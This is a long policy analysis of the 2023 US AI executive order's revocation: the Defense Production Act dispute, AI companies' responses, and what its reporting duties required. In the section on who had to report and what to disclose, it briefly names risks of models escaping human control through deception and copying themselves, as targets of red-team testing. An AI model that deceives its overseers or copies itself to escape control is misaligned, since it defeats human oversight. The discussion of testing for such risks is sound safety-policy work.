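Some critics of the 2023 order argued that Biden had no legal power to demand the reports. A president needs authority from the Constitution or Congress to bind private companies by executive order, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *The AI Executive Order*. For the reporting duties, Biden's order cited the Defense Production Act without specifying a provision. Title I of the Act lets the president require manufacturers to fill government orders first, and Title III lets him spend money to expand the production of essential goods. Title VII includes a power to collect information from companies.

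On 3 November 2023, days after the order was issued, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2023), a free-market group, raised concerns about Biden's use of the Defense Production Act "under the guise of 'national security'". In February 2024 Sean Reyes of Utah and 19 other state attorneys general wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the order was about regulating technology, "not about encouraging the production of anything". House Republicans took up the argument at a hearing on 21 March 2024, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Nancy Mace, who chaired it, called this use of the Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said Biden had turned a law meant to encourage production into one that curtailed innovation. In his opening statement, Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat,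 defended the order's balance between innovation and fairness but did not address the legal question.

Chilson made the fullest case at that hearing. He argued that Congress passed the Act so that the government could obtain what it needs to defend the country, and that the Act's power to gather information mostly serves studies of whether industry can produce enough. Biden wanted test results and security details for products sold to the public, from companies that might have no government contract. Chilson thought these duties would, if anything, discourage production. He added that Congress was considering 78 bills on AI and that a president could not bypass it with "a general reference" to an old law. He also said there was no emergency, since American companies already led the field and Biden's request for "ongoing" reports suggested that he saw no end to the supposed crisis.

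Ashley Mehra (2025) reached a similar conclusion from the Act's wording and history in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Presidents had used the Act for Korean War supplies, the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and COVID-19 vaccines, all when the country needed more of something physical. Mehra thought both parties had already stretched it, Trump to keep meat-processing plants open in the pandemic and Biden to relieve a shortage of baby formula. She objected that Biden's order on AI dealt with distant threats, and with problems such as discrimination and job losses that have no direct link to defence.

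The order's defenders relied on the power to collect information. The Act entitles the president to require reports "to perform industry studies", a phrase Mehra herself quoted, and companies can supply a report without producing anything for the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) followed this approach, proposing to add the new duties to the Commerce Department's existing regulations on surveys of the defence industry. The department justified the rule by the need to keep that industry secure and competitive, according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, strongly endorsed the aim of ensuring that safe and reliable AI would be available for national defence and the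 protection of critical infrastructure in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*.

The defenders have the stronger argument about emergencies. The Act's stated purpose includes meeting defence needs in "peacetime", so Biden did not have to show that there was a crisis. The Act's definition of national defence also covers protecting critical infrastructure, including computer systems. The critics have a stronger case when they say that regular reports on a commercial model's safety test results go well beyond a survey of what suppliers can make. Trump revoked the order before any court had decided, but a court might have accepted a narrow rule about national security risks and rejected a broad one.

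The associations whose members would have had to report were less combative than the think tanks. Before a House subcommittee hearing on the order, Szabo complained in NetChoice's *Biden’s AI Red Tape Wishlist Gets Congressional Oversight* that Biden had chosen to increase presidential power over innovation, but did not name the Act. The Chamber had warned in 2023 that agencies must respect the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, under which they need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Quaadman aimed that warning at agencies such as the FTC, not at the reporting duties. When the Commerce Department asked for comments on its rule in the autumn of 2024, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a conservative group, called the rule an abuse of the Act and wanted it withdrawn. SIIA (2024) recognised the department's expertise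 and its responsibilities under the Act but objected to the burden of quarterly reports.

Some conservatives welcomed the revocation on constitutional grounds, whatever its effect on innovation. Americans for Prosperity praised Trump for "preserving the proper limits of presidential emergency powers", The Washington Times reported the day after the repeal. Other critics of the order still saw a need for some of what it did. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, complained of the order's "vague and burdensome" rules but told the Washington Examiner that basic monitoring of the top AI labs was "essential for national security".

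A year later, in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought Hegseth probably had in mind the powers of compulsion in Title I. He called the reporting duties Biden had imposed a "far more modest" use of the Act and noted that Republicans had condemned even those as overreach. But he thought Biden's use of the Act had made it harder for Anthropic to argue that it does not cover AI at all. Chilson had warned in 2024 that the order would set a precedent for presidents to regulate the economy without Congress.

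## Large firms and OpenAI: goodwill for the administration, little said about the order

Executives of the largest technology firms had plenty of chances to comment on the revocation, which came in the week of the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. Leaders of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft were talking to reporters there, and other executives had gone to Washington for Trump's inauguration. They spoke warmly about the new administration and its plans for data centres, but none is known to have said that week whether Trump was right to revoke the 2023 order.

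### In Davos and Washington

Bloomberg News interviewed three of these executives in Davos. The Edge Malaysia (2025) carried the article on 22 January, a day before Trump signed the replacement order. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said it seemed clear that the administration was "going to be encouraging of tech and tech growth". Ruth Porat, president of Alphabet, Google's parent company, said Trump's team wanted to "clear away some of the impediments to investing" in data centres and other infrastructure. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, saw "a real willingness to lean in" on technology and AI.

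All three were talking about the administration. Porat came closest to discussing policy, but she was talking about construction, which the reporting duties did not restrict. Hassabis also said that Trump was getting advice from people who understood the latest technology. Bloomberg named Elon Musk and David Sacks as two of the people shaping Trump's policy, but Hassabis's one sentence is weak evidence that he welcomed their views on regulation, especially as Musk had repeatedly warned that AI could threaten humanity.

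News reports made the remarks sound more like a judgment of the repeal than they were. Bloomberg described Trump's revocation of the order and then said that some technology leaders in Davos had "praised his approach". *WEF* (2025), a report by the German broadcaster DW, said that some people had cheered Trump's decision, and it quoted the same words from Hassabis.

Porat and Friar also talked about competition with China. Porat said it was not "a foregone conclusion" that America would keep its lead, and Friar said that "we should not be naive" about Chinese investment. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data-labelling company Scale AI, made a similar point in an open letter to Trump that week.

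Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, praised an executive order on AI that Trump had issued in 2019 to promote research, training and access to foreign markets. Smith said that Trump now had "an opportunity to bring even more energy to that", according to GZERO Media's *Trump's early action on AI* (2025). At the event, which GZERO held in partnership with Microsoft, he also called for agreements between countries to ensure that AI chips sold abroad "wouldn't be diverted for improper uses".

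Sam Altman joined Trump to announce Stargate. Industry sources told Axios (2025) that Altman had been in frequent touch with Trump and had spoken to him by phone about the venture just before the inauguration. The Axios report quoted Trump on the venture but included no comment from Altman on the 2023 order.

Meta, Amazon and Nvidia are not known to have commented on the revocation that week either. A photograph in *What the Trump presidency means for the tech industry (so far)* (Nusca, 2025) shows Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai at the inauguration. Nvidia and Microsoft joined Stargate as technology partners. Any company with business before the government had reason to make such gestures.

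### Power, permits and chips

The best argument for the firms' silence is that they had more important things to ask for. In Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), published on 3 January, Smith wrote that the company expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, more than half of it in the United States. OpenAI had urged Biden's officials to support data centres that would each use five gigawatts, enough to power entire cities.

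Sites of that size need electricity and permits, and the federal government can speed up or delay both. On his first day, Trump declared a national energy emergency, which Nusca thought could let him open new power plants faster and keep old ones running. Trump also promised to use an emergency declaration to speed up approvals for Stargate, according to Mintz's *President Trump Starts First Week with AI Executive Orders and Investments* (2025).

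Smith also discussed export rules in his January post. He argued that America and China were racing to spread their technology to other countries, and that whichever got there first would probably win. He gave the example of Huawei, which used Chinese subsidies to outsell Western makers of telecommunications equipment in much of the developing world. He wrote that America could not afford to slow its companies "with heavy-handed regulations". In the next sentence he asked for a "pragmatic export control policy", which suggests he meant export rules rather than the 2023 order. The post does not mention the order.

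The reporting duties mattered little by comparison, and the firms' 2023 pledges to test their models still stood. An executive who criticised the repeal in Davos would have had little hope of reversing it and might have lost goodwill that the company needed to get a power connection or an export licence. Staying quiet was reasonable, whatever the executive thought of the order.

This explains why the order was a low priority for the firms, but not whether they welcomed its repeal. Axios expected that Silicon Valley's leaders mostly "won't shed tears" as Trump took apart Washington's unfinished rules for AI. Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, told Bloomberg that Trump was making way for more investment "where there's less risk of regulation", though he thought it would hurt the country later. If he was right, the large firms gained something from the repeal, even if the reports had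 been little burden to them.

Stargate is poor evidence that the repeal led to new investment. Axios pointed out that companies had been rushing to build AI data centres for two years, and they would probably have spent the money whoever was president. Its partners must also have planned the venture before Trump took office, since Altman and Trump were already discussing the announcement by then.

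### Caution and the search for favour

Some observers thought that fear and self-interest explained the friendly tone. Axios wrote that Trump's sudden policy changes had put chief executives in "a defensive crouch". It said Zuckerberg had joined Trump's camp enthusiastically, while others stood outside it "paying ritual tribute". A Semafor (2025) report from Davos, headed "Don't criticize Trump", found "a blend of actual and forced optimism" among business leaders. Its reporters learned that asking about the Trump family's new cryptocurrencies was the quickest way to end an interview. Tal Cohen, president of the Nasdaq stock exchange, advised companies to get "in the room" with the administration to avoid becoming "an unintended consequence".

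The large AI firms had particular reasons to be careful. Axios noted that the biggest technology companies still faced antitrust investigations and lawsuits. In March, the Federal Trade Commission was continuing a broad inquiry into Microsoft that covered its AI investments, according to a Bloomberg report cited by FGS Global (2025). NBC Chicago reported that OpenAI was in a legal battle with Musk, who owned a competing AI company and was one of Trump's top advisers. Stargate gave Altman a way to deal with the president directly. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank had made a similar announcement just before Trump's first term, when he promised to invest $50 billion in America.

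This evidence makes it likely that executives chose their words carefully, but it does not show that any of them privately regretted the repeal. Fear would explain why nobody criticised Trump's decision, but not why Hassabis, Porat, Friar and Smith praised other things instead. Praising the repeal was safe, as NetChoice had shown, and a company that only wanted favour had good reason to do it. The executives may have been indifferent to the order or divided about it. Companies that had worked with Biden's officials would also have found it awkward to praise the repeal.

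Their caution had limits. In March Google asked Trump's officials to use existing immigration powers to help American companies recruit AI specialists from abroad, even though Trump had made restricting immigration a priority.

### What changed between Biden and Trump

Microsoft's statements allow the clearest comparison, because the company stopped talking about Biden's order but kept asking for NIST's work. When NIST asked for advice on the tasks Biden had given it, Microsoft said it was "keen to support" that work, including through a consortium run by the AI Safety Institute. It also wanted NIST to develop more detailed guidance on red-teaming and on tracing where digital content comes from. In January 2025 Smith asked Trump to build on "the best AI steps" of the previous four years in international diplomacy. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) quotes Microsoft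 telling the administration two months later that "properly resourcing NIST is vital" to America's lead in AI standards.

Google was more critical of past policy. In March 2025 it complained that AI policymaking had "for too long" paid "disproportionate attention to the risks", and said this was starting to change under Trump. These comments, in Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), come closer to approving of the revocation than anything its executives said in Davos, but Google did not mention the 2023 order. The Biden policy it criticized by name was the rule limiting exports of AI chips, which it said placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies.

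Google had a practical reason to concentrate on exports, because the export rule was still open for comment until May, while Trump had already ended the reporting duties. The lack of a similar complaint about the duties is therefore only weak evidence that Google didn't consider them a serious grievance.

Google also recommended that Trump keep the guidelines Biden's officials had written on managing the risks of AI in national security, including minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. It supported its request that agencies buy AI from several suppliers by citing Biden's 2024 memorandum on government purchasing, which Trump had ordered his officials to revise.

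### What they wanted from the AI Action Plan

OpenAI and Google sent their proposals on 13 March 2025. Carvão and colleagues read 45 of the submissions closely, 16 of them from large technology firms and AI developers, and used language models to sort the rest. They concluded that industry generally wanted little regulation, though companies' views differed. They described OpenAI, Amazon and Meta as accelerationists and Microsoft as an advocate of "responsible AI". The accelerationist label fits OpenAI's hostility to state laws but not its proposals on testing.

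Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, opened by quoting Trump's replacement order. He then proposed that the Commerce Department run a single "front door" to the federal government for AI companies, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Participation would be "purely voluntary". Companies that took part could have their models tested at secure government sites and receive classified information about threats, and would find it easier to win government contracts. Officials would keep up with the risks of new models and help set standards for testing them.

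In return, OpenAI wanted protection from state laws. Lehane counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and proposed that participating companies be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as California's SB 1047. Trump could not grant this himself. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress. Fortune (2025) noted how often OpenAI invoked China to support its case. Lehane argued that state laws would put American companies at a disadvantage because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

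Biden's order let the government demand test results without offering companies anything in exchange. OpenAI proposed that companies share the same kind of information voluntarily in return for relief from state laws, which Biden's order had left alone. This could attract companies that had no legal duty to cooperate, but a company that disliked the terms or had something to hide could stay out. OpenAI's more detailed federal proposal in 2026 also gave the evaluator no power to stop a model's release, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out.

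Google also wanted voluntary federal testing and an end to state laws on frontier models, but it did not make one a condition of the other. It thought the government should be able to evaluate models in areas where the government has "unique expertise", including cybersecurity and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It suggested that NIST and the Commerce Department could create the tests and help build up private testing companies. In its summary, Google complained of "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development".

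Like the trade associations that had written to Trump the day before, Google hoped that testing at home would help it abroad. It added a suggestion that governments formally agree to accept one another's "home government" tests, so that a developer could enter a foreign market without another official test. Because the American tests were voluntary, foreign officials might reasonably ask what would happen if a developer declined to take one.

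Microsoft asked for a well-funded NIST, which implied support for federal work on testing, though the company emphasised standards and public trust. It preferred rules based on risk and tailored to each industry. Neither Carvão and colleagues nor PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI* reported any request from Microsoft about state laws or mandatory reporting. By their accounts, it asked for a modernised electricity grid, government data for training models, more training for workers and laws against deepfake fraud.

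Amazon and Meta also supported government work on testing, at least through the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum asked the government to keep investing in the science of AI safety and security. It also said that officials had knowledge and intelligence about chemical, biological and nuclear threats that did not exist outside government. In its own submission, Meta focused more on open models and warned that differing state laws would create an "unworkable regulatory environment".

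None of these companies is known to have asked Trump to bring back the reporting duties. OpenAI wanted strong protection for any information that companies chose to share. Google opposed compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to get around a model's safeguards. It preferred the model cards and technical reports that developers already publish. Its objection is a good argument against making companies publish sensitive details, but a weaker one against Biden's reporting duties, because those reports went to the government in confidence. Google itself recommended "secure data-sharing" for the most capable systems.

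The companies' main priorities changed little afterwards. When the Trump administration published the AI Action Plan in July 2025, the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) included a statement from Amazon supporting "consistent standards" for secure and responsible development. In October, OpenAI (2025) welcomed the plan's attention to chips, data, talent and energy, and called electricity "a strategic asset".

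Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's xAI signed new agreements in May 2026 for the Commerce Department to test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Microsoft said in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that rigorous testing was essential to building trust in advanced AI. But by July, Microsoft's Brad Smith was calling Washington's AI policy "regulation without transparent or complete rules", according to Nolan's *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (2026). The rule Biden's officials proposed in 2024 would at least have specified what companies had to report and how often.

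## Anthropic and Scale AI: a tolerable loss, if model testing continued

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered directly about the revocation, while other executives in Davos avoided doing so. On 22 January 2025, two days after the revocation and a day before the replacement order, he told Bloomberg News that the 2023 order was "a relatively simple thing that didn't do much". He called it "a good thing but also not a big deal that it's being taken away", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says OpenAI’s ‘Stargate’ Venture Seems ‘Chaotic’*.

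Amodei's second remark probably meant that the order had been good and that losing it was a minor matter, though out of context it could suggest he was glad to see it go. Bloomberg reported that he "downplayed the impact" of the repeal, not that he welcomed it, and within weeks Anthropic was asking Trump's officials for more government testing of AI models.

Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, took a similar position that week. He embraced the new administration, agreed with parts of the old order and wanted someone to test frontier models.

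### How a useful order could be a minor loss

Amodei's published remarks don't explain why losing a good policy was unimportant. One possible reason is that Biden's order mainly required developers to give the government information, and Anthropic already produced much of it for other reasons.

In an archived account of its practices, Anthropic (2024) dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to September 2023, a month before Biden signed the order. Under this policy, the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and adds safeguards when a model reaches a set threshold. It also publishes a "model card" with each new model, describing the model's limitations and safety test results. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the AI Safety Institute examine their new models before and after release, according to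 FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. That November the American institute and its British counterpart released their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Anthropic could continue all of this without the reporting duties, and its voluntary pledges of July 2023 still stood. Companies that made similar pledges that September intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). No such regulations were imminent in January 2025.

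On this view, the order was useful because it applied to every developer of the largest models and regularly gave officials information. Losing it mattered little to Anthropic, which would keep running the same tests and could still share the results with the government. The law firm Mintz (2025) also called the repeal "to some degree a symbolic first move" by a president who wanted to set himself apart from Biden.

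The argument overlooks that Biden's officials could ask for a developer's training plans, whereas a model card comes out only when the model is finished. It also assumes that the AI Safety Institute would survive. NIST (2024) traced the institute's origins to the 2023 order, and when Amodei spoke, Trump had not said what would happen to it. If Trump had closed the institute, Anthropic's testing agreement would have been useless.

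### Chips, power and government testing

Amodei had stronger views on chips than on the reporting duties. He told Bloomberg that he hoped Trump would continue Biden's restrictions on chip exports to China, because he feared that an authoritarian government could gain control of advanced AI. "I'm very worried about 1984 scenarios, or worse," he said. He also supported Trump's plans to build more energy capacity for AI and wanted simpler regulatory and permitting processes.

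Anthropic set out its requests in more detail on 6 March in a submission on the AI Action Plan. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that it was among the first technology companies to publish one. Anthropic (2025) did not mention the 2023 order, but it asked Trump to "preserve the AI Safety Institute" and build on the agreements the institute had signed with developers. This request was plainer than those made the following week, when the 14 trade associations asked for voluntary evaluations without naming the institute and OpenAI talked of "reimagining" it. Anthropic took some risk by defending a body that Biden's officials had set up, so its request is good evidence of what it wanted.

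Anthropic also wanted NIST to develop tests for national security risks with the help of intelligence, defence and homeland security officials. The government would need computers that could handle classified work, and a team that understood both national security and AI.

Anthropic supported the request with two recent findings. In its own tests, its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at helping with some aspects of biological weapons development, and voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes confirmed this. The company had also tested DeepSeek's R1, which answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the questioner obviously meant harm. Anthropic did not think R1 had dangerous capabilities, but it wanted officials to be able to check future models quickly, including foreign ones. The reporting requirements in Biden's order would probably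 have been little help with foreign models like R1, because American officials would have struggled to enforce them against a Chinese company.

OpenAI and Google wanted government testing to stay voluntary. Anthropic went further, arguing that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them. But it thought officials first needed the ability to produce and assess that evidence. It also wanted the government to encourage companies to share more about how they develop, test and secure their models, and to work towards a common standard for doing so. Biden's reporting requirements had a similar purpose but were compulsory.

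Much of the submission dealt with the subjects Amodei had raised in Davos. Anthropic proposed building 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, ten times what it expected training a single frontier model to need. Unlike Google, it wanted Biden's pending limits on chip exports tightened. Anthropic thought the limits left room for smuggling, because buyers in many countries could order up to about 1,700 advanced chips, worth some $40 million, without a review. It asked Trump to consider lowering that number.

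### The commitments missing from Anthropic's website

On the day Anthropic published its submission, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that the company had deleted commitments it made under Biden. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had noticed the change. The commitments came from the voluntary pledges of July 2023, not from the 2023 order, and included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination.

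Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that this "isn't a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he said. People of Color in Tech also reported that he said the removal was unintentional, but the words it quoted are only about whether Anthropic's policy had changed.

The archived copy of Anthropic's web page is consistent with Clark's account. It lists the White House pledges fourth among eight sets of commitments. The page is dated 19 November 2024 but describes a research project that Anthropic launched in February 2025, so it could show the list either shortly before the deletion or after the repair. The Midas Project also found that Anthropic had left its commitments on sexual abuse imagery in place, and the archived list shows that it had made some of those to the White House too. It therefore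 seems unlikely that Anthropic was removing everything connected with Biden. It is harder to tell whether someone wanted the pledge on bias to be less visible, at a time when several technology companies were removing language about diversity from their websites.

### Wang's letter and Scale AI's business

Wang had travelled to Washington for the inauguration. In an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, he said that Trump's team had already "set the tone for a very productive administration". He was vaguer about the revoked order, saying it "had a lot in it". He declined to name anything harmful in it and said there were "certainly some parts of it that we strongly agree with".

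Wang didn't specify those parts, but they probably included testing. When his company, Scale AI, joined a consortium run by the AI Safety Institute, it said the group would contribute to priorities in Biden's order, including guidelines for red-teaming and for evaluating what models can do.

On 21 January Wang addressed an open letter to Trump and promoted it with a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. The advertisement's message was that "America must win the AI war" (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). The letter, published by Scale AI, was mostly about government spending, jobs, energy and federal agencies' use of AI. Wang's fifth and last recommendation was to "ensure safety without stifling innovation". He wanted rules tailored to particular industries and uses, and tests of frontier models "to address unforeseen risks". Agencies would look for gaps in existing rules,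 and NIST would develop standards for the tests. Biden had given NIST much the same job in the order Trump revoked the day before the letter.

Wang agreed with Andreessen Horowitz that regulators should focus on how people use AI, but he did not think that was enough. Officials can ban a harmful use only if they have thought of it, and testing could reveal dangers nobody had expected. Wang did not say whether developers should have to take the tests, or what should happen if a model did badly. He also put safety second, telling Albergotti that "leadership is the number one goal."

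Scale AI stood to make money from testing because it sells an evaluation service, whose users it says include OpenAI and the Defense Department's AI office. In February 2025, about three weeks after Wang's letter, the AI Safety Institute chose the company as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, FedScoop reported. Under the agreement, developers of any size could have Scale AI test their models and then decide whether to share the results with the institute, a choice the 2023 order had not given the largest developers. In its announcement, Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive.

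Wang's advice on spending also suited his company. He thought the government put too little of its AI budget into data, and Scale AI's main business is supplying data for training models. Albergotti thought it would be a "huge mistake" to dismiss such ideas as self-interested hype. The company's commercial interest in testing doesn't make testing a bad idea. It also only partly explains why Wang was so calm about the repeal, because a firm that sells evaluations might well have gained customers from a law that made developers report their results.

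### Less careful developers

Amodei seems to have judged the order by its effect on companies like his. But a reporting duty matters most when a developer would otherwise keep bad results to itself. Frank Pasquale, the Cornell law professor who criticised the repeal, said the goal of guardrails "was to help guide companies away from building unsafe products". He worried that the government might now leave companies to decide for themselves, according to The Edge Malaysia.

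The voluntary testing agreements did not replace Biden's reporting duties, which had covered anyone who trained a large enough model. In February 2025, FedScoop named only OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that had formally signed agreements with the AI Safety Institute.

A careful developer can also weaken its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it loosened a core commitment. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the argument for the change, which was that a company holding back alone would fall behind its competitors and do little to reduce the overall risk. It warned of "a vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages companies to loosen them further. A legal duty on every developer would avoid that problem.

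In Anthropic's defence, the reporting duties were a weak check on careless developers too. Officials could read an alarming report, but the order gave them no power to stop the model's release. A testing requirement, which Anthropic said it would accept if the evidence justified one, could be a stronger check.

The reporting duties would have helped supply the evidence that Anthropic wanted the government to have before making testing compulsory. Officials learn about the risks of unreleased models largely from developers' own test results, and they learn nothing from a company that refuses voluntary testing. They can test a model once it is public, as Anthropic did with R1, but by then others can use it too, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw it.

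Critics can also say that Amodei made the repeal easier to accept. If the head of a company known for worrying about safety called the loss minor, others had less reason to demand a replacement. But Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who helped write the order, called the repeal "self-defeating for our country and dangerous for our people and the world", Axios reported.

Anthropic had reasons to be agreeable. Amodei told Bloomberg that the company was already talking to Trump's team about AI policy. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) later pointed out that AI companies that displease the administration can lose government contracts and influence over policy. The article covered Amodei's response to David Sacks's attacks on the company in October 2025. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025),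 Amodei said he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance's recent comments on AI and offered to work with "anyone serious about getting this right".

But Amodei was willing to criticise Trump's projects. In the Davos interview he called Stargate "a bit chaotic", a day after Trump announced it at the White House. A year later, when Trump moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Amodei said, "I think this is crazy," and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Both criticisms suited Anthropic commercially, since Stargate was a rival's venture and chip controls hold back Chinese competitors, but they also risked annoying the president. The simplest explanation for his mild reaction to the revocation is that he thought the reporting duties mattered much less than chips.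 His remark about the order came after the revocation, so it cannot have influenced it, and there is no evidence that it stopped anyone from seeking a replacement.

Government testing continued, although the testers depended on the administration's support. By May 2026, according to Axios, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had lost his job as director of the renamed institute after four days. Anthropic kept working with the institute, and in August 2026 it joined other companies in accepting a voluntary framework for government review, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). It also continued to ask for more disclosure. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, its response to the plan Trump published in July 2025, the company welcomed the support for safety testing but called transparency standards for AI development a crucial next step.

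## What the reporting duties required and what they cost

Critics called the 2023 order onerous, while Dario Amodei, who ran one of the companies it was aimed at, thought it "didn't do much". This disagreement is easier to test than most in the debate because the duties on AI developers take up less than one of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register, and the Commerce Department later estimated how many hours companies would need to comply.

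### Who had to report

Section 4.2 covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" what the order called dual-use foundation models. These were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, could do many different things, and were good at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block those abilities.

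Nobody can apply that definition to a model that does not exist yet, so Biden set numerical thresholds to use until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The main threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word in the training data). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens would just about reach the threshold.

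Biden's order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, well above what the leading models of the time had used. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power goes into AI models, thinks Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, with between 1 and 4 times 10^25 operations, similar to OpenAI's GPT-4. The threshold was 2.5 to 10 times that estimate.

The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order does not explain the difference, but even a fairly small model of this kind might help someone design a dangerous virus. Far more developers could afford a training run of that size, plausibly including a university or a young biotechnology company. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models of all kinds that had probably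 passed 10^23 by May 2025, though the lower threshold did not apply to those trained mainly on ordinary text.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report, whether or not they were training anything. The rule covered machines in a single data centre, linked by fast connections, with a combined theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip in 2024, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers often use for training, so it would have taken about 100,000 of them to meet the threshold. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training runs often achieve less than half of a cluster's maximum speed, so a month is more realistic.

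### What they had to disclose

Developers had to tell the government about their current and planned training, and about who owned and held the model's weights. They also had to describe how they protected the training and the weights, both physically and against hackers. Finally, they had to report the results of red-team tests and explain what they had done to make the model safer.

Biden's order listed the red-team tests companies had to report on until NIST wrote its guidance. These tests covered whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, use other software to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Owners of computing clusters had to disclose only each cluster's existence, location and computing power.

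Section 4.2 did not require companies to hand over the weights themselves, the training data or the source code, and it did not clearly oblige them to run any tests. Until NIST's guidance arrived, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing in those areas "that the company has conducted", so a developer that had tested very little could comply with a very short report. This kept the cost down, but officials would have learned least about the models whose developers had been least careful. They could at least have inferred from an empty report that the company had not looked for dangerous abilities.

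### Reporting without approval

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order required companies to "provide" information and to "report" clusters. It did not require them to get the government's approval before releasing a model, as people sometimes say. It set no standard for models to meet and no waiting period. The Commerce Department had no power to refuse a release, unlike the Food and Drug Administration, which has to approve a medicine before a company can sell it in the United States. When the department proposed detailed rules in 2024, the law firm Mayer Brown described them to clients as "a mandatory reporting requirement" (*US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development*, 2024).

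The first of the eight principles in Biden's order called for ways to "test, understand, and mitigate risks from these systems before they are put to use", which could be mistaken for a required check before release. The order also asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. People who feared that reporting would lead to licensing could fairly cite that passage, although it asked only for advice to the president.

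### From the first survey to the proposed rule

Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department sent a survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop models of this kind. Companies had to answer it, although officials later called it a pilot.

The department then tried to make this reporting routine. Under the rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, a company would email the department every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. The department would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to respond to any request for clarification.

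A company that had completed the survey would only have to report changes since then. A company that no longer had anything to report would still have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

This schedule was not tied to release dates. Suppose a developer finished testing a model in early June and released it later that month. Its next notification would be due on 15 July. If the department sent its questions that day, the developer would have until 14 August to answer, when the public could have been using the model for well over a month. Officials would probably have known since the spring that the model was coming, and could have asked about it then. But the timetable did not ensure that they would see the final test results before the model's release.

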